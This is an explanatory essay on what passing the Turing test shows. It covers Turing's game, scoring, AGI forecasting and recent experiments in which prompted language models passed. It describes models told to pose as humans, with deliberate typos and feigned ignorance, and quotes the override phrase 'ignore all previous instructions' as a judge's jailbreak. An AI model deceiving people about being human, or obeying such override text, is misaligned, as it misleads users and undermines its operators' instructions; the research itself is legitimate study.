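# What passing the Turing test shows about machine intelligence, economic value and existential risk

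## The Turing test and what a pass is said to prove

In the Turing test, a judge holds a conversation by text and must tell a machine from a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, calling it the "imitation game". A machine passes when judges mistake it for the human often enough, but the required rate, the length of the conversation and the choice of judges vary between versions. For decades people treated a pass as the sign that machines had become intelligent. Some forecasters also took the date of a pass as the date when machines would begin to transform the economy or endanger humanity. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, have now passed short versions of the test, so it is possible to check what follows a pass. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports one experiment in which they passed.

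### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" but within a page replaced it with a game, because he could describe the game in fairly unambiguous words. Answering the original question would first require defining "machine" and "think". If their meaning lay in ordinary usage, an opinion poll would have to settle the matter, which he thought absurd.

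The game begins with a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, though saying that she is the woman doesn't help, since the man can type the same thing. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper he has a man play the other part, which gives the test its familiar form, in which a machine pretending to be human competes against a real human. The interrogator is also called the "judge", and the real person is also called the "human witness", "confederate" or "foil".

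The players communicate only in typed messages, ideally over a teleprinter, partly so that their voices don't give them away. The more important reason is that text draws "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". Turing saw little point in dressing up a thinking machine in artificial flesh, and he did not want to mark it down for doing badly in a beauty competition any more than he would mark down a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. One limitation is that the judge "cannot demand practical demonstrations", so witnesses can brag as much as they like, and one can claim to be a good plumber without having to fix a pipe.

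The judge can ask about nearly anything in text, though. Turing held that question and answer would suit "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", and his sample questions cover a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines to write, a sum and a chess ending. The witness takes about thirty seconds to do the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, interprets the error as Turing's deliberate way of showing that a machine should be free to make mistakes.

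The argument depends mostly on this breadth. A machine built for one subject could do well if its makers knew the subject beforehand, but here the judge picks the subject, can change it halfway, and can ask follow-up questions. Turing shows the purpose of those questions in his reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet out of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing imagines an examiner questioning the machine about its own poem. Asked why it wrote "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", the machine replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. When the examiner suggests "a winter's day", it replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing notes that examiners already use this kind of oral examination to learn whether someone understands a thing or has picked it up "parrot fashion". A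 test that restricts the topics, or stops after a handful of exchanges, therefore seems to lose part of what made a pass impressive.

Turing did not specify how long the game should last or how many games to play, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, and scholars still disagree about how to score it. The five minutes and 70 per cent that people often quote as the pass mark come from a prediction he made about the end of the century. Gonçalves doubts that Turing meant anyone to run the test, and reads it as a thought experiment because Turing kept changing the players to suit the argument. Yet Turing also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting and then "doing the experiment described", and he imagined someone using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics. Gonçalves takes the remark about the experiment as a call to build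 learning machines, not to recruit judges. That is hard to reconcile with Turing's plain wording, but the dispute matters less than it might because other people ran the test.

### One conversation partner or two

In the 1950 game, which is a three-party test, the judge talks to one human and one machine at the same time and decides which is the human. In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single partner and decides whether it is a human or a machine.

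Turing's oral examination about the sonnet is, in his words, the game "with the player B omitted". He set out a fuller version on BBC radio in January 1952, in the discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* In this version, a jury replaced the lone interrogator and faced one hidden player at a time. Each jury had to judge "quite a number of times", and sometimes the hidden player really was a man.

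The change alters what a score means. In a three-party test, the judge knows that exactly one of the other two parties is a machine and has to choose which. A judge who cannot tell them apart will be right about half the time, however suspicious or trusting he is. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human, so 50% is chance. A rate reliably above 50% means that judges find the machine more convincing than the person.

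In a two-party test, the judge's temperament affects the result. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing worried that jurors might call every player a machine "without proper consideration" to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled. Such a juror would identify every machine correctly without being able to tell machines from people. Conversely, if a trusting judge calls 70% of all partners human, a machine will score around 70% with that judge even if it imitates people badly. A two-party score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the same judges accept real people as human.

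### Enough for thinking, but not required

Turing himself raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but is very different from what a man does, and lose the imitation game for that reason. A man who tried to pass for a machine would also do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away, but nobody would conclude that he cannot think. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that if somebody nevertheless builds a machine that plays the game satisfactorily, "we need not be troubled by this objection".

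In his reply, Turing treats passing the test as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, so a machine could fail it and still think.

- A condition is *sufficient* for something if whatever meets the condition has the thing. Being a sparrow is sufficient for being a bird. It isn't required, since a gull is a bird too.
- A condition is *necessary* for something if nothing has the thing without meeting the condition. Having married is necessary for being a widow. It isn't enough, since most wives are not widows.

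Passing the Turing test is sufficient for a property if every machine that passes has the property, and necessary if every machine with the property can pass. A single machine that passes but lacks the property refutes sufficiency, and a single machine that has the property but would fail refutes necessity. Neither counterexample affects the other claim.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reads Turing as offering a sufficient condition for thinking but not a necessary one, and therefore not a definition. In a 1952 radio broadcast, he said he did not want to give a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* uses the same point to dismiss the common complaint that the test is chauvinistic because it recognises intelligence only in things that can chat with us. That complaint would hold only if passing were necessary for intelligence. The entry's example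 of an intelligent machine that could fail is one that refuses on moral grounds to lie, and so would lose as soon as the judge asked whether it was a machine. Turing's own example is a machine that would give itself away by the "deadly accuracy" of its arithmetic. He expected a machine programmed for the game to hide this ability by making deliberate mistakes.

Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, hold the reverse view, that a machine that fails the test is not intelligent but passing is not enough to show that it is. According to the entry, they must have a rather different test in mind.

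The claim that passing is "sufficient" for intelligence can be read as a stronger or weaker guarantee. On the strictest reading, an unintelligent machine that passes is inconceivable. A milder reading rules such a machine out only in the physical world as we know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours a still weaker reading, which it also attributes to Turing. On this reading, success in the game should raise one's confidence that the machine is intelligent, by an amount that depends on how long the questioning lasts, how skilled the judges and human witnesses are, and how many games the machine plays. One short game against beginners would count for a little, and a run of later failures could cancel it. This is probably the most sensible reading, though it is the least suited to identifying a single day on which a machine passed.

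Forecasters want to date a development, and the Turing test limits that date differently depending on whether a pass is sufficient or necessary for the development. If a pass is sufficient, the development arrives no later than the first machine that passes. If a pass is necessary, the development arrives no earlier than the first machine that could pass. The two dates coincide only when both conditions hold. Someone who relies on the test as a warning needs a pass to be necessary, because otherwise the development can come before any machine passes.

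### How a game became a milestone

Early researchers in artificial intelligence were less careful than Turing about definitions. Gonçalves recounts that John McCarthy and Claude Shannon wrote in 1956 of "the Turing definition of thinking". A year earlier, they and two colleagues had described the problem of AI as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. The idea also spread to popular culture. The narrator of *2001: A Space Odyssey* says that the ship's computer HAL "could pass the Turing test with ease", and treats this as settling whether HAL can think.

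Gonçalves explains the test's long life by saying that nobody knew what human intelligence was and that Turing expected this to remain so for some time. A criterion based only on behaviour doesn't require that knowledge. People who disagree about what thinking is can still agree on whether the judges picked the machine. They can also bet on the year a machine will pass, which they can't do with a prediction like "machines will understand". Turing himself gave an approximate date for an approximate level of success, and the forecasting site Metaculus later ran a question on a demanding version of the test.

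The field of AI largely abandoned the Turing test as a working benchmark years ago, according to an article in *Science* described in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an announcement from the Cambridge research centre CHIA. The article adds that the test's focus on human-like intelligence still shapes how people talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do.

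The claim made for the test has grown since Turing proposed it. He offered the game as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. He considered the fear that the consequences of thinking machines "would be too dreadful" only as a bad reason for denying that machines could think, and he judged that it called for consolation more than refutation. His case for the game does not involve whether a machine that plays it well would also be worth paying for or dangerous, so those claims need separate arguments.

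### The exchange of January 2023

A short exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people often debate the risks of AI, shows the problem. Epoch, which studies trends in AI, had asked the forecasting group Samotsvety when it expected AGI to arrive. The group met on 21 January 2023, and three days later *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023) reported an average probability of 31% for AGI by 2030.

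The group chose to forecast when someone would develop a system that can pass an *adversarial* Turing test, in which the judges make a serious effort to identify the machine and the human witnesses do the same to prove they are human. The human standard was a person who answers knowledge questions better than 95% of the population and can consult experts. The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it more human than at least a third of the human witnesses.

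The authors acknowledged that judges might still be able to unmask an AGI long after its capabilities and economic value had become very high. They therefore told the forecasters to take the definition "in spirit" rather than literally.

The commenter aogara replied the same day that the adversarial Turing test "seems like an odd definition to forecast on", for two reasons. First, people might still be able to tell machines from humans long after machines had become economically transformative or capable of taking over the world. Nuño Sempere, one of the post's three authors, had already argued this in an essay. Second, a machine that passes might have no economic impact, perhaps because of regulation or because replacing human labour costs too much. It might also pose no meaningful existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future.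 To pose such a risk, the machine would have to pursue goals that conflict with ours (be "misaligned") and be strong enough to overpower us. The commenter also suggested other things to forecast, including economic growth.

Misha Yagudin agreed and pointed back to the instruction about the spirit of the definition. A week later, aogara called that fair enough but was not fully persuaded. aogara argued that people think of AGI "too monolithically" and that the concept they loosely refer to "breaks down in important ways", above all between economic impact and existential risk.

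The commenter seems to have the stronger argument. The test was attractive because it replaced a concept nobody could define with an observable event. Forecasters who set the event aside whenever it doesn't match the concept are back to forecasting the concept, and no trial could then prove them right or wrong. Reading the definition in spirit does keep forecasters from wasting effort on odd cases, and it may be good enough for a small group that shares a rough idea of AGI.

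Taken to the letter, the objections turn into four separate claims, each with its own kind of counterexample.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| A pass is sufficient for economic impact | A machine passes, but the law keeps it out of use or it costs more than the workers it would replace |
| A pass is necessary for economic impact | A machine transforms the economy while judges can still pick it out |
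| A pass is sufficient for danger | A machine passes, but pursues no goals, or pursues harmless ones, or is too weak to overpower anyone |
| A pass is necessary for danger | A machine becomes able to take over while judges can still pick it out |

The right-hand column contains two kinds of reasons. Regulation and cost are facts about the world around the machine, so no conversation with it, however long or hostile, could reveal them. Goals and strength are properties of the machine itself, so a harder test might in principle detect some sign of them, although a judge who is not allowed to ask for practical demonstrations would have difficulty measuring strength.

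In January 2023 these cases were all possible, but none had been observed. A possible exception refutes only a claim that allows no exceptions. If machines that pass were nearly always valuable, or nearly always dangerous, the date of a pass would still be worth predicting. Finding out how often such machines are valuable or dangerous requires evidence from actual machines.

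## Experiments in which language models passed

People claimed that machines had passed the Turing test before language models could hold a conversation, and researchers now build checks into their experiments because of those early claims. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that follows simple rules to imitate a psychotherapist. Users still attributed human qualities to it, a tendency that researchers now call the ELIZA effect. Because of this effect, a machine can do well in the test either by imitating people expertly or because the judges are credulous.

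The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, offered a silver medal to any program that fooled half the judges in a three-party test. The organisers tried games of between 5 and 25 minutes and never awarded the medal, according to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025). In 2014, the organisers of an event marking sixty years since Turing's death announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. They used Turing's prediction about the end of the century as the pass mark, so a machine had to fool only 30% of judges. Temtsin and colleagues object to treating the prediction as a pass mark.

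Goostman's developers had also presented it as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave judges a reason to excuse its poor answers. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls asking Goostman whether it read *The New Yorker*. It replied that it read so many books that it didn't remember which ones. Marcus describes its replies as largely canned, and cites a 2012 analysis of how the program changed the subject or made a joke whenever it could not answer.

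In the online game "Human or Not?", more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall but in only 60% of games against a language model, which is slightly better than guessing.

Jones and Bergen (2024) made the first claim of a pass from a controlled experiment with language models, in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They recruited 500 people for a two-party test in which each judge talked to one partner for five minutes. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50% of the time and ELIZA 22% of the time. They took real people for human only 67% of the time. GPT-4 passed by the criterion set in advance, because its score was not reliably different from 50%, but it scored reliably lower than the humans.

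### The three-party experiment

Jones and Bergen then ran the harder, three-party version of the test, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (preprint March 2025; published in *PNAS*, May 2026). The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 online workers recruited through Prolific. Each person played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human witness, and learned nothing about the results between rounds.

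The judge saw two chat windows side by side and sent the first message in each. Each player could send one message at a time, of up to 300 characters, and the machine's replies were delayed slightly so that its speed wouldn't reveal it. After at most five minutes, the judge chose which witness was human and gave a confidence level and a reason. The typical conversation had eight messages, about four from each side, and lasted 4.2 minutes.

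The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. The researchers tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each with two prompts. In the plain prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. In the persona prompt, they also asked it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Both prompts included recent news and things that participants would know, such as the pay for the study or the current psychology courses. GPT-4o received only the plain prompt and served, with ELIZA, as a baseline.

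The table gives the win rates over all 1,023 games.

| Machine | Students | Online workers | Both groups | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 72.8% | 185 of 254 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 56.3% | 139 of 247 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26.4% | 47.1% | 38.2% | 47 of 123 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 27.7% | 42.1% | 35.5% | 50 of 141 |
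| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 23.3% | 31 of 133 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 16.7% | 25.4% | 21.6% | 27 of 125 |

Both groups picked GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt as the human more often than they picked the real person. LLaMa's 56% is an average across the groups, with online workers picking it more often than the real person and students slightly less often. Students were better at spotting every machine, possibly because they could ask fellow students about the latest slang or the lunch spots on campus. They still picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student more than two-thirds of the time.

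### What 50% and 73% mean

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges cannot reliably pick out the human. Their starting hypothesis is that the judges are guessing, in which case the machine would win half its games. The machine passes unless it loses too often for guessing to explain. A pass with a win rate of around 50% therefore means that the experiment did not detect a difference between the machine and a human, and small experiments often miss differences that exist.

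A machine that played ten games would pass even if judges correctly identified it in eight of them. If the judges were guessing, the probability that they would misidentify it in two games or fewer would be 56/1024, or about 5.5%, which is just above the customary 5% threshold.

In "Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test", GPT-4.5 without the persona prompt won 32 of its 76 games against online workers, which was not significantly below one half (P = 0.09). Because the test statistic grows with the square root of the number of games, four times as many games at the same win rate would have doubled it and made the result a clear failure. The paper does not claim a robust pass for this version, because the model lost decisively among the students.

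Including ELIZA guards against this problem. If judges had been guessing throughout, or if the experiment had been too small to detect a bad imitator, ELIZA would also have scored near 50%. It scored far below that in both groups, so the design can detect a large difference, though it could still miss a small one. LLaMa with the persona won 49 of 108 games against students, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 55%. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within five points takes nearly 400 games, more than any single machine played.

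GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more than 50% of its games, so its result does not have this weakness, but it raises a different problem. Judges took the machine for the human in 73% of games, so a judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. The conversations therefore contained something that distinguished GPT-4.5 from people, but the judges mistook it for a sign of being human.

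Jones and Bergen reply to this objection that people also differ in how human they seem. If two real people competed, one might win more often because of his personality or way of writing. They say the test measures how closely a witness matches the judge's idea of a human and how much the witness differs from the judge's idea of a machine, so a machine can beat most people at it, just as it might write better poems than most people.

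The reply seems right but incomplete. A very likeable person might also win 73% of such games. But randomly chosen people playing against each other must win half their games on average, so GPT-4.5 did not behave like a typical participant. It is accurate to say that judges could not identify the machine, but too strong to say that it was indistinguishable from a human. Nobody told the judges that they were usually wrong, so they could not have exploited the difference during the experiment.

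### What the judges asked and what misled them

Most judges did not conduct anything like Turing's oral examination. They made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day or job, and in 50% they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked whether the witness was human, and in only 12% did they test knowledge or reasoning. One game can fall into several of these categories.

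Judges were most often right when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" meant to override the model's prompt. Few judges tried either. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because the models were trained on text full of people describing such things. In the two-party study of 2024, by contrast, judges were right 75% of the time when they asked about human experiences and 78% of the time when they asked about logic or maths. These are only correlations. Jones and Bergen caution that strange messages may make the model easier to identify, or good judges may just be more likely to send them.

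Judges most often explained their verdicts by citing linguistic style (27%), such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation (23%). Many said only that they could "just tell". They were most accurate when they pointed to how a witness handled questions, such as always asking one back, or when they judged a witness human because it did not know something. A machine in this test has to hide knowledge that most people lack, much as Turing expected it to hide its skill at arithmetic. Some of ELIZA's wins were similar, because judges found it sarcastic or rude and concluded that an AI would not behave like that.

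Being able to ask questions helps judges tell people from machines. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) gave transcripts of Turing tests to people who had not taken part in the conversations. These readers were less accurate than the original judges, and their overall accuracy was below chance.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a Finnish experiment of 36 three-party games, run in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2. The researchers expected the model to fail because Finnish texts are relatively scarce in training data and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. In earlier games of this kind, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had struggled to pass as majority Finns. In the final verdicts on ChatGPT, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

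The judges also gave a verdict after every question, 178 in all, and the researchers sorted these by the kind of evidence the judge used. When judges relied on language, wrong verdicts outnumbered right ones by 35 percentage points. Right verdicts outnumbered wrong ones by 14 points when judges relied on signs of a personal self, such as memories or tastes, and by 29 points when they relied on what they knew about language models.

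Colloquial Finnish was the worst cue. Judges explicitly cited it in 23 cases, always as a sign of a human, and they were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The first witness, writing in slangy Finnish with a comma missing, advised not worrying about what others think. The second advised taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge picked the first as human because of the spelling and the slang. Judges would have been right in 15 of the 17 decided cases if they had treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of the machine. Mistaking a sign of the machine for a sign of a human in this way could produce a win rate like GPT-4.5's.

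The Finnish result is weaker evidence of a pass than the American one. Thirty-six games are too few to rule out that the judges were moderately good or moderately bad at spotting the machine, and the researchers did not include a weak machine like ELIZA to check that their judges could detect one. They also instructed the model to match the length of the human's answer, which removed a possible clue and, as Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge, may have helped the model.

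### How much depends on the persona prompt

GPT-4.5's win rate doubled from 36% to 73% when it was given a character to play, and LLaMa's rose from 38% to 56%. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* summarises the instructions as write casually, make typos, be bad at maths, know little and don't try too hard. Temtsin and colleagues think the persona in the 2024 study, who was young, "kind of sassy" and not very knowledgeable, resembles the Ukrainian boy Goostman played. With both characters, the judge can explain weak answers without concluding that the speaker is a machine.

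Marcus concludes that the success is still largely down to tricks, and adds that without the persona "ChatGPT gets beaten by ELIZA". The ELIZA claim overstates the result. Machines played only against humans, so the two never competed directly, and GPT-4o scored only about two points below ELIZA, a gap that chance could easily explain. GPT-4.5 without the persona scored higher than ELIZA. With only the plain prompt, OpenAI's two models still did poorly, since neither scored *significantly* better than ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

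Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that ELIZA also does what its programmer wrote. Without a prompt, they say, a language model would fail trivially, because it would identify itself as one. They add that developers could instead train the prompted behaviour into the model, and that it would be odd if this changed the verdict. Finally, they argue that tricks may explain why a model fails but cannot fully explain why one wins, because a winning machine must seem more human than the real person it is compared with.

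The first three replies are convincing if the question is whether such a machine can exist, because it plainly can. The last is less convincing. Before the main experiment, the researchers tried five prompts and seven models and kept the combinations that worked best, but they did not coach the human witnesses in the same way. The researchers suggest that people might have matched the machine's score if they had also been asked to play an introverted 19-year-old.

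The prompt shows a gap in what the models could do unaided. Bergen, quoted by UC San Diego, said they could appear human-like but perhaps could not work out "what it would take to appear human-like". The Finnish experiment suggests that this gap has narrowed, because no expert on Turing tests had to write the prompt, though a person still had to ask for it. Segersven and Henttonen described their study to the model and asked it to propose a prompt. It suggested a Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes as if on a phone, forgets details, dodges some questions and avoids lists and balanced arguments. The researchers used that prompt and added only the instruction on length.

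### Short chats and untrained judges

The other main complaint is that the test was too easy. Marcus wrote that fooling many people for a short time "doesn't mean you could fool a trained judge for hours". The evidence on the length of the test differs from the evidence on the skill of the judge.

To test the effect of time, Jones and Bergen recruited another 205 online workers for 396 games of exactly 15 minutes, which judges could not end early. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. The typical conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before.

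| Machine | Win rate in 15-minute games | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with persona | 59.3% | 89 of 150 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 55.6% | 84 of 151 |
| ELIZA | 16.8% | 16 of 95 |

Both language models passed again, and in the longer conversations, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. The first result therefore did not depend on the five-minute limit, though extra time may still help judges somewhat. LLaMa was the only language model that played both versions. Its win rate among online workers fell from 65% to 56%, a drop that could easily be chance. GPT-5 scored lower in the longer games than GPT-4.5 did in the shorter ones, but the difference could come from either the game length or the change of model.

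Temtsin and colleagues removed the time limit and got the opposite result. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, they put judges and witnesses in separate rooms and let each judge talk until he was ready to decide. Judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, after 14 minutes on average. The team also ran Turing's original game, in which a man imitates a woman, and judges were right in only 16 of 37 games, after 24 minutes on average.

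The New Zealand researchers suggest that short time limits may explain why models passed in other studies, because a judge in a hurry asks simpler questions and has to divide five minutes between two witnesses. The model and its instructions seem a more likely explanation for the difference. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and the researchers told it to answer "in formal language" while making frequent grammatical errors, nearly the opposite of the slangy persona that worked in San Diego. GPT-4o, also without that persona, lost almost four games in five even with a five-minute limit. Game length also did not predict whether a judge was right in the New Zealand data, but judges misidentified the machine only once, which is too few errors to reveal much of a pattern.

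The length of a game is also a poor measure of how much questioning it involves. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the players judged and answered at the same time, and the average judge asked about five questions, close to the number asked in a five-minute game in San Diego.

The critics have a stronger case about the judges' skill. In San Diego, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made judges more accurate, which suggests that casual familiarity does not help but is little evidence about whether training would. One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Large language models pass the Turing test* tried the researchers' public version of the game and asked how many words his own sentence contained. The machine answered 8, then claimed to have recounted and repeated its mistake. The human answered 9 and seemed puzzled by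 the follow-up. This was a single game against an unidentified model, but it shows the kind of question a practised judge would ask and most participants never did.

In a 1952 broadcast, Turing said that the jury "should not be expert about machines", and the New Zealand team excluded computer scientists and philosophers for that reason. Another commenter in the forum discussion pointed out that Turing's prediction concerned an average judge and five minutes of conversation, and that the new result fulfils it, a quarter of a century late. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa exceeded the predicted 30% overall even without the persona, and ELIZA, playing against online workers, fell less than three percentage points short. The prediction set a low standard, and the critics are asking for a different and harder test.

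None of these experiments had trained judges question a recent model for hours. The Loebner Prize used expert judges, but the programs were much weaker. Jones and Bergen propose games of an hour or more, judges with expertise in AI or psychology, rewards for correct verdicts, and practice with feedback. Feedback may matter most, since the San Diego judges' main problem was trusting the wrong signs.

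Segersven and Henttonen describe the closest thing to a trial before experts, a Turing test among rock climbers, though it covered a narrower field. The language model got the facts and slang of the sport right, but its answers about fear and the discipline of training were not convincing.

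## What a pass says about a machine's intelligence

A pass can be good evidence that a machine is intelligent without proving it. The evidence is stronger if an unintelligent machine would rarely pass. Suppose that every machine is either generally competent, able to do most of the intellectual tasks that people can, or a mimic, able to keep up a conversation but do little else. Real machines fall somewhere in between.

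In an invented example, 20 of 100 machines are competent and 80 are mimics, so a machine chosen at random has a 20% chance of being competent. All of them take a short Turing test, which 80% of the competent machines and 60% of the mimics pass. Since 16 competent machines and 48 mimics pass, a machine that passed has a 25% chance of being competent. All 100 then take a two-hour test with expert judges. The competent machines do as well as before, but only 5% of the mimics pass, so 16 of the 20 machines that pass are competent, or 80%.

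| Invented example | Competent machines that pass | Mimics that pass | Chance of competence after a pass | Chance of competence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short test | 80% | 60% | 25% | 11% |
| Two-hour expert test | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% |

A pass multiplies the odds that a machine is competent by the ratio of the competent machines' pass rate to the mimics' pass rate. That ratio is 4/3 for the short test and 16 for the expert test, and it differs only because mimics pass the expert test less often.

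Ten short passes would be as strong evidence as one expert pass only if each pass were independent of the others, in which case ten factors of 4/3 would multiply to about 18. But a trick that fools one group of students will probably fool the next group too, so repeating the test mostly shows that the trick is reliable.

Nobody has measured the real rates. ELIZA lost more than three-quarters of its games in San Diego, so the crudest mimics fail even a five-minute test, but that is weak evidence about better ones.

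### Open questions are hard to prepare for

The case for taking a pass seriously rests on the wide range of questions Turing allowed. A mimic can prepare only for questions its makers foresee, so each further question may expose it. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) criticizes the test but still accepts Turing's claim that a machine able to pass would have to be intelligent.

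Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, argue that current language models already have general intelligence. (One of the four authors, Leon Bergen, is not the Bergen who ran the San Diego experiments with Jones.) "The machines Turing envisioned 75 years ago have finally arrived," they write, in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

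But very little of their case rests on the Turing test. Erika Johnson, in an account for the university, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest, which the authors call "Turing-test level", covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans ever make. The authors hold that the best models meet the first two.

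The argument rests mostly on its expert tier, and the San Diego result is only part of its lowest tier. The paper says that "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates". It therefore gives a reason to think that today's models are intelligent, but not much reason to think that a pass shows it. It shares Turing's method of judging a machine by what it does, as we judge other people without looking inside their heads.

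Examiners publish old olympiad and exam papers, so a model may have trained on problems much like the new ones. A judge in an open conversation can make this less likely by inventing a question on the spot, although most of the San Diego judges didn't try to.

Critics also question what the authors have shown. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, points out that they define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. Some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body, so a machine without one seems to fall short of their definition. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects that the authors slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". This matters because many people understand the second term as a commercial milestone, while the authors, according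 to Johnson, say that profitability is not part of intelligence.

### Block's machine with stored replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass an hour-long test with "the intelligence of a toaster". It looks up every reply in a list of conversations its programmers wrote in advance, and works out none itself. The list contains every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one side's replies make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and repeats the process.

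Block compares this to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He looks like a genius until you learn his method. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the machine produces it.

Block answers the objection that nobody could build such a machine by arguing that it only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. He calculates the scale of the problem himself, starting from an estimate of 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical sentences of twenty words and supposing, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10<sup>15</sup> of them mean something. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

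That seems right, and the example refutes the strictest reading of Turing, on which an unintelligent machine could not conceivably pass. But the strength of a pass as evidence depends on how often mimics really pass, and here Block's calculation helps the test's defenders. No real machine could get through a long, open test on stored replies alone, so a machine that passes must produce most of its answers some other way.

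Even for a short test, a table covering everything the judge might say would be too large to build. In a leaner version of Block's machine, the programmers store one reply to each thing the judge might say, so the number of entries grows only with the judge's possible messages. The judge sent about four messages in a typical five-minute game in San Diego. On Block's figures, a table for that game would need 10<sup>60</sup> entries, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. But a mimic doesn't need the full table for a short test if most judges ask about the weather or the witness's day.

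Block suggests something similar, a hybrid that combines a fairly small store of conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. It would only have to do as well as ordinary people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble. He admits that such tricks "merely postpone" the explosion in the number of conversations, so the hybrid is less likely to pass a longer test.

In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin uses the stored-reply machine to argue against Chen and colleagues. He thinks language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being bigger than the visible universe. His argument assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Block accepted that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, even though people had built it.

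Deciding whether a language model has such mechanisms probably requires looking inside it. Millière also argues, in *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, that behaviour provides limited evidence and that researchers should study the mechanisms behind it. Those mechanisms matter most if the question is whether the machine thinks. If the question is only what it can do, they matter mainly because they affect how it will handle questions nobody has asked yet.

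### Questions that take a human life to answer

French argues that the test demands too much. He imagines a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there cannot define flight, so they agree to certify that a machine can fly if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Anything that passes can certainly fly, but helicopters, bats and even albatrosses fail. French thinks the Turing test is similarly narrow because it detects only human intelligence.

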